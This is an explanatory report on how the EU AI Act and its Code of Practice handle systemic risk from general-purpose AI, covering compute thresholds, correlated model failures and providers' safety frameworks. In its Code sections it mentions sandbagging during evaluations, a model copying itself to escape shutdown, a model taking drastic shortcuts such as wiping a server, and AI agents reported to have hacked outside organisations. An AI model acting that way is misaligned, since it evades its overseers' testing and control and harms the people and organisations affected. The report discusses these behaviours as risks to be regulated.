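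Ross, So and colleagues (2026) connect shared failures to capability in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each response that the gap between an asset's price and its true value could not explain. If this unexplained part has variance σ² for each model and correlation ρ between models, its average across N models has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance.

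More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The study covered only seven models, so it is weaker evidence about providers than the much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues. But both studies suggest that a bank can't get rid of the problem by using another company's equally advanced model.

Similar behaviour can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders rose. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors then grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline. The agents were the same in both experiments, so testing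 one agent on accurate information would have missed the danger.

A good objection to much of this research is that two models may both get a question wrong because it is hard, just as two students who fail the hardest question in an exam haven't necessarily copied from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, taking the difficulty of each question into account. Much of the apparent excess similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg worked on both papers, and Raghavan helped to formalise the idea of monoculture, so the objection comes from within the field.

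Their second experiment complicates the result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to make mistakes independently, because the statistical method treated every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The similarity appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They concluded that there is some monoculture in one of the two data sets, and that nobody can yet tell whether there is any in the other.

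Why models fail together matters less to a bank supervisor than to a computer scientist. If ten fraud detectors all miss the same unusual attack, customers lose their money whether the detectors share a design or the attack is hard to detect. The cause still affects the remedy, because buying a different model won't help if the attack is hard for every model to detect.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends shared systems more directly. It argues that if firms can choose freely whether to adopt a common technology, the harm to society is likely to be modest. In its simulations of hiring, a single shared system that combined several algorithms did best, separate algorithms came a close second, and one ordinary shared algorithm did worst. This is a sound reply to the claim that shared systems must be less accurate, but it concerns the quality of ordinary decisions. Ten firms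 that rely on one combined system would all still stop if it went down.

### The case for starting with the model

The AI Act's approach has the practical advantage that a provider can control its own model. It can test whether the model helps people make viruses, change the training and protect the model from theft. It usually can't tell which banks use a competitor's model or how those banks would react to one another in a crisis. A provider could reduce ecosystem risk a little, for example by updating different customers on different days. But Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting shared dependence on any single model, and a provider could do that only by turning away customers. A public authority that can see the whole market is better placed to set such limits.

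Severity is a further reason to regulate a model before a network forms around it. A model that could help to kill a million people would deserve attention even if it had one user. Nagaraj and Lee's analysis supports acting early in such cases, because monitoring can't replace prevention if nobody can intercept a harmful action in time or reverse it afterwards. Their proof assumes that nobody can intercept the action in time, so it doesn't show how often that is true in practice, but it is plausibly true for the release of a virus.

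Hacker and colleagues object that defining systemic risk by the abilities of single models contradicts decades of research on interactions between components. This is a fair complaint about the name, and Schwarcz's warning about calling every large failure "systemic" also applies. It is a weaker objection to the duties themselves, since a danger can need regulation even if its name is wrong. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good practical reasons to limit the duties to certain models.

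The term "systemic risk" could do harm if it led officials to think that the AI Act had dealt with ecosystem risk. The Act covers some of that risk, because its definition takes a model's reach into account and Recital 110 mentions chain reactions. If Ross and colleagues are right, the most capable models are also the most likely to fail in the same ways, so the Act may cover some of the models that create ecosystem risk, even though it selects them for their capabilities rather than their shared failures. But its systemic-risk rules would probably not cover the fraud detector, and a provider could examine its own advanced model thoroughly without learning that its competitors' models had the same weakness.

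### What can one system show?

The 2019 Guidelines asked developers to check the properties of a system in its setting. Those checks can't find ecosystem risk. In the ten-firm example, every tool has the same 1% failure rate whether or not the firms share a model. Jo and colleagues also note that their measure of excess similarity isn't a property of an isolated model and depends on which other models and questions one includes. A checklist could include a question about shared failures, but a developer would need information about other companies to answer it.

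Model-level hazards are easier to find in a single product. A tester doesn't need to know anything about competing models to check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus. A list of properties could therefore include the ability to help make a virus. But the list couldn't show whether that ability puts the model in the Act's systemic-risk class, because that depends on how the model ranks against others.

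## Why does training compute trigger the duties instead of intended use?

General-purpose models have no intended use to classify them by, so the AI Act relies mainly on training compute, which a company can estimate before the model exists. But compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, so companies can contest a model's classification, and the Commission can add models below the compute threshold.

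### Two ways into the rules

Suppose a small firm sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The program is high-risk because hiring is one of the uses in Annex III. The amount of compute used to train it doesn't matter, so it would be high-risk even if the firm trained it on a laptop.

The provider of a large model first checks whether the model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute and another 126 that might have it. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets the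 criteria but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one job.

The provider then compares the model's total training compute with the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the total is below the threshold, the provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model.

The CV firm has some control over its classification, since it decides what purpose to sell the program for. The provider of a large model can't leave the systemic-risk class by writing "not for medical use" in its terms. If the CV firm builds its program on such a model, both sets of rules apply, with the firm responsible for the hiring tool and the provider for the model.

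### Working out the number

For many large language models, the Commission suggests a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it trains on). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

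Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024), with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Llama model has little more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, so most of the difference comes from the amount of training data.

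| Example | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool (invented) | 10 million | 100 million | 6 × 10^15 | High-risk because of its use |
| Small language model from the Commission's guidelines | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose |
| Model the size of GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Probably general-purpose |
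| Model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks.

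The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when it had crossed the threshold.

### Two weeks to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*, a copy of the Act's text. The Commission expects companies to estimate their training compute before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Notice can therefore be due before training finishes.

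Suppose a company used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that performed poorly because of bad data. It could cite the model's weak benchmark scores in its notice to contest the presumption. The Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold, so the same argument would be harder to make at 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, the company sees a draft decision and can respond.

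The company must comply with the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers its argument. This is strict, but if a challenge suspended the duties, every provider would have a reason to file one. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or the company's information turns out to be misleading.

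The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which according to Recital 111 include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. So how people use a model matters for designation, even though the model has no single intended purpose.

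### What counts as training?

Companies rarely train a model once and stop, so the Commission had to decide what goes into the total. As a general rule, it counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had already interpreted the Act's preamble this way, and noted that an American executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations left this unclear.

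If a company has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts toward the threshold, unless the problems are publicly available. The company can leave out failed experiments and the training of "reward models", which grade another model's answers. It can also leave out safety tests. This is sensible because a company near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

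The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, even if the provider gives it a new name. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a version released today may share that deadline if it comes from the same training run as one of those models. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because companies don't always publish the technical details.

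Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 threshold for training a new model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these limits.

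DLA Piper has seen institutions materially change an open model's capabilities with far less computation. Someone could, for example, retrain a downloadable model on a small set of examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This would make the model much riskier, but under the rule of thumb whoever did it wouldn't become the model's provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

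### The case for compute

The guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but a regulator can ask about it before a model is available to anyone. Training compute also tends to rise with capability, and Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy because it is linked to benchmark performance.

Compute is also fairly hard to dispute because the use of chips and electricity leaves records, while experts can disagree about how well a model reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as the Act's most concrete way to identify models with systemic risk. A small company is unlikely to cross it by accident, because training a model with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

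The records are much less useful to the public. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that companies don't disclose the training compute of most well-known commercial models. Outsiders therefore estimate compute from capability, even though the law uses compute as a proxy for capability. For example, Epoch AI identifies models above the threshold partly by looking for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have crossed it.

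### Where compute misleads

Training methods keep improving, so companies can get the same capability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, so a company could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Meanwhile, the leading companies would have moved far ahead, so some models above the threshold would no longer be among the most advanced.

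Distillation is a bigger problem. A small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student's provider doesn't have to count the computation that trained the parent. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 8 billion parameters. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on it takes another 5 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, although training the parent took nearly four times the threshold.

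The student will probably be worse than its parent at most things, so counting all of the parent's training compute would exaggerate what the student can do. But the student might keep the particular skill that made the parent dangerous. If a company distils its own model, the Commission might treat the student as another version of the parent, though the guidelines are unclear on this.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The computation that updates the model counts towards its total training compute. But an operation used this way may improve an ability such as programming much more than an operation used to train on more text. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different abilities.

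The compute a model uses when it runs doesn't count toward triggering the duties. With the same training, a model may solve a problem in an hour that it couldn't solve in a minute. Under the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories are expected to consider the computing resources available when people use a model. This helps with models already in the systemic-risk class, but it doesn't add new ones.

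These are good objections to using compute as a measure of danger, but weaker ones to using it as a first filter. Providers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The second safeguard works only if the Commission is able and willing to use it.

### The protein model that escapes

ESM3 is a family of AI models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help scientists develop vaccines, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

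In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgments on the model's documentation and didn't test them in a laboratory. They also cited researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

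They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. They put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which suggests that lawmakers had biology models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. Under its guidelines, such a model normally generates language or turns text into images or video, while ESM3 generates proteins. Annex III doesn't list protein design as a high-risk use either, so ESM3 seems to fall outside both the systemic-risk and the high-risk rules.

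Qureshi and colleagues probably give the wrong compute figure for the version that worries them most, the smallest one, which anyone can download. According to the paper, that version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper's larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which is available only through the developer's own service, with safety filters. If so, the downloadable version falls below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. It would then be further outside the rules than the paper suggests, and the Commission would find it harder to apply them to it.

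Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3. They would also like it to revise the guidelines. The current guidelines leave some room for a broader interpretation because they allow exceptions for models that show significant generality without meeting the rule of thumb. Still, calling a model general-purpose because it does many different things with proteins stretches the term.

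They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. An amendment would be slower but cleaner. Another option they suggest is adding biology models to the EU's export controls, but this would do little about misuse inside the EU.

### Measuring capability directly

The Act allows regulators to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks as well as compute. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

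The regulator would choose varied tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and combine each model's results into a single weighted score. The weights would come from principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the combinations of scores that best capture how models differ. The regulator would then compare this score with a threshold based on a reference model. As a simplified example, suppose three tests have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model scores 80, 70 and 60. Its combined score is 73, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities if the reference model scored 70.

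This method could identify an efficient or distilled model that the compute threshold misses. But a company can run the tests only once it has a model, and it would have a reason to make the model score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss ways to prevent this. They also recommend updating the method every six months, which seems necessary because one of the tests they name, the programming benchmark HumanEval, was already too easy for the best models when the report came out.

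The choice of reference model would remain a policy decision for the regulator. A general score is also weak evidence of specific dangers. For example, ESM3 would fail every test written in English, however good it was at designing proteins. The method would be most useful for deciding whether a model near the threshold belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission now has to decide such cases by judging whatever evidence the provider sends.

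### How many models are covered now?

In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* counted one model available in the EU with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and a few more that had probably crossed that threshold, including GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models worldwide by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. There doesn't seem to be an official count, but the number is probably now well above 30.

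The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The number of models could be larger, since one provider can have several. But the chairs warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon cover many models that were no longer among the most advanced. They suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, make the presumption easier to contest, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

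Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. A threshold of 10^26 would have cut the number of models covered in April 2025 from about 30 to two. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, so raising the threshold once wouldn't keep the number low for long.

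If the duties are meant only for the few most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, the 10^25 threshold is already too low. The case for keeping it is that a model doesn't become less useful to attackers when its competitors improve. A model that crosses 10^25 today is probably more capable than GPT-4, the model that lawmakers knew they were covering in 2023.

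By 27 July 2026, the Commission had not moved the threshold, which the amended Act still gave as 10^25. It also doesn't appear to have publicly designated any model or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The AI Office has received information from providers and held technical talks with them since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. But until the Commission publishes the list, outsiders can't be certain which models are covered or whether the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 providers was right.

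## What must a provider do about systemic risk under the Code of Practice?

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider whose model is in the systemic-risk class must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Under the Code of Practice, each provider sets that limit itself and has to justify it to the AI Office.

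### Legal status and signatories

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act. That is stronger than the wording of the safety chapter, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the law.

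By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and it is unclear why the counts differ. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so many signatories probably have nothing to do under it.

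### Writing the framework

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model writes software well and can work at a computer for hours without supervision. The company must write a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether to accept them. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

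In the framework, the company describes its risk levels and the safeguards it needs at each one. It also estimates when it will have a model at a higher risk level than any it has now. During training, it has to run quick tests at points it has chosen in advance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for companies to adapt. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), includes a quick test each time effective compute doubles. Effective compute is roughly training compute adjusted for better methods.

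The company also has to name the people responsible. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees the process while the heads of research and product manage the risks their own work creates. A chief risk officer with no responsibility for products monitors them, and an internal auditor reports to the board on whether the process is good enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for dividing these jobs.

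### Identifying the risks

Appendix 1 of the safety chapter gives the company two ways to identify systemic risks. The first is an open search through five types of risk:

- **Public health:** bad medical advice leads many people to stop taking a medicine.
- **Safety:** a model that controls equipment causes a major industrial accident.
- **Public security:** terrorists use a model to plan attacks.
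- **Fundamental rights:** employers across the EU reject applicants because of a model's bias.
- **Society as a whole:** a few people use a model to gain far too much power.

The company then examines the characteristics of each risk on its list. Three are essential and are the conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as being specific to high-impact capabilities. Six others make a risk more likely to count as systemic, and an engineered virus could have all of them. They are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people do disproportionate damage.

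This step can remove risks from the list. Suppose the hospital's triage vendor builds its program on the company's model, which underrates heart attacks in women. The company would list this as a risk to fundamental rights. But if older models made the same mistake just as often, it could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it from the list.

The company also looks at where each risk comes from. A **capability** is something the model can do, such as wiping a server. A **propensity** is something it tends to do, such as taking drastic shortcuts when it gets stuck. An **affordance** is something its circumstances allow, such as access to the administrator's password. A model with all three might wipe a hospital's server while trying to fix a minor fault, but would be much less likely to without the password. Other sources of risk include how many people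 use the model and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

The second way is a fixed list. The company must assess four specified risks, even if it thinks its model poses none of them.

| Specified risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | The model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse | A beginner gets enough help to grow a dangerous virus |
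| Loss of control | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model copies itself to an outside computer before its developer can switch it off |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks | A small gang attacks hundreds of hospitals at once |
| Harmful manipulation | The model enables strategic distortion of what large groups or powerful people believe or do | A campaign holds a different persuasive conversation with each of a million voters |

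None of the four is specifically about fundamental rights, although rights are one of the five types in the open search. For every risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

### Analysing one of them

For cyber offence, the company would start with information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts. It would then test the model, and its testers have to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant criminals could. A tester who gives the model ten minutes and no tools may conclude that it can't break into anything, when a criminal could give it a day and a full set of hacking tools. The testers also have to reduce the chance of "sandbagging", where a model performs below its ability during a test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate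 for most evaluations.

Next, the company models how an attack would unfold and estimates its probability and severity. Suppose 200 gangs try to break into hospitals each year and 2% succeed. If the AI model raised the success rate to 5%, successful attacks would rise from four to ten a year. The company could report an estimate like this, but the Code also allows a label such as "moderate". A label is easier to defend when the evidence is poor, but it makes the reasoning harder for others to check.

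### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company compares its results with risk tiers, the levels of danger it defined in its framework. Tiers must be measurable and based mainly on capabilities. At least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company plans for more dangerous models before it has them.

METR's example of a tier for cyber offence covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security that could stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough, and companies are free to define their tiers differently.

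The company must also add a safety margin. Suppose its model can solve five-hour challenges half the time, and the company thinks better tools could extend this by 60%, to eight hours. The company should then treat the model as having reached the tier.

If the company finds all the risks acceptable, separately and together, it can go ahead. If not, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The same test applies to developing the model further and using it internally.

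### Safeguards, reports and incidents

The provider chooses its own safety measures, but they must be appropriate and hard to get around. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor what users ask for, or give access to a few vetted customers first.

The security rules are more specific and require the company to plan for an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company must also plan for insiders, including employees and the model itself, and for any other attackers it expects, which for a leading company probably include foreign governments. A model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it will cover more models as downloadable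 ones improve.

Before releasing a model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report also includes test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before release. It can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

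If something goes wrong after release, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, possibly because a breach may still be spreading while the company writes its report. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, so these rules may soon matter in practice.

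### From required properties to acceptable risk

Under the Code, a provider assesses how much harm its model could do and decides whether that risk is acceptable. The expert group's 2019 list instead concerned whether a system had properties such as robustness, transparency and fairness.

Several of the 2019 requirements reappear in Appendix 1 as sources of risk, including the level of human oversight, discriminatory bias, poor reliability and a lack of transparency. A model that nobody could explain failed one of the 2019 requirements, but a company that follows the Code can release such a model if it concludes that the lack of explanation doesn't make any systemic risk unacceptable.

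The newer method is better suited to rare and severe dangers. A model could be accurate, well documented and fair to every group of users, and still help someone make a nerve agent. Checking those properties might not reveal this danger, but asking about harm directly would. The outcome still depends on how much risk the company decides to accept. Laux and colleagues had already criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for letting developers judge which risks were acceptable in high-risk systems.

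### Do providers mark their own work?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly set their own criteria for compliance and for what counts as "frontier" AI. They decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them.

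Companies set their risk criteria in advance, but this constrains them only partly. CSET acknowledges that providers choose how much risk to accept, but points out that they can't freely adjust their tolerance just before a release. However, a company could set a lax limit from the start or rewrite its framework later. It would have to record the changes and send the AI Office the full text within five working days, so the regulator would notice. The public might not, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

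Outside testing is a stronger check. For each systemic risk, qualified evaluators independent of the company must test the model before release, with two exemptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create any materially different danger. This is reasonable for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. However, a model released before the Code came out can also serve as the comparison, even if it never went through the process, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

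The other exemption applies if the company looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption could matter for biological weapons, where few people have the right expertise.

After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

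The AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. This is an improvement on the 2019 checklist, whose results were confidential to the organisation that filled it in. But the AI Office needs people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. When the Code came out, its chairs called for 100 staff in the unit responsible for AI safety, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

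### What experts expected to work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts carried out while the Code was being drafted. Of the 303 people invited, 76 replied. They rated 27 measures for how well each would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Loss of control was not one of the four.

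The eight measures that stood out are below, each with the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would work.

| Measure | Agreement | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Companies report serious incidents to authorities |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluations required, with two exemptions |
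| Outside assessment of how companies test | 63–83% | Outside assurance only "as appropriate" |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | An example of a healthy risk culture |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Responsibilities required, structure flexible |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several suggested safeguards |
| Red lines set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% | Companies set their own limits |

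The Code includes measures similar to most of these. The clearest difference is in the last row. For each risk, at least half of the experts thought that limits set by someone other than the company would work, but the Code lets companies set their own. Support for outside limits was weaker than support for incident reports, so the survey doesn't show that this was the Code's most important omission.

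The results are also probably too optimistic about how these measures would work in practice, because Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the survey includes few people who would have to carry out the measures. It also records what experts expected, not what happened when companies tried the measures.

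### What signatories have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's public summary under the Code and also covers a Californian law on advanced AI (OpenAI, 2026). Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The AI Act contains no such figures.

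OpenAI's framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical risk if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good idea because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, small increases in risk could add up to a very dangerous model without any one of them looking alarming.

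OpenAI describes no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, since a company can detect an influence campaign more easily when it sees many conversations. But harmful manipulation is one of the four risks the Code specifies, and signatories may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI therefore seems to fall short of the Code, unless the full version of its framework that it gives the AI Office contains tiers.

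Outsiders also can't easily tell when a model has reached a tier. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached one, but the published tiers don't include those scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which is the kind of caution the safety margin is supposed to produce.

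Anthropic has published a framework with tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control by AI. The list omits manipulation, but this is weak evidence about how Anthropic follows the Code, because it wrote this framework for the Californian law. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, also had a framework, with a version dated July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

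Outside reviews of such frameworks have been critical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The companies had published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the scores are only indirect evidence about compliance with the Code.

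There doesn't yet seem to be a public assessment of how well signatories follow the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks were limited, partly because little information was public and no standardised external audits existed. It also said that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The AI Office should be able to learn more, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

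## Can a human oversight requirement express the risk of losing control?

Human oversight was the first requirement on the expert group's 2019 list, and loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess. The two are closely related, because overseeing a system properly means being in control of it. A developer can satisfy an oversight requirement by giving people the means to supervise and stop a system, but whether people lose control also depends on how the model behaves when they use those means.

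### In the loop, on the loop and in command

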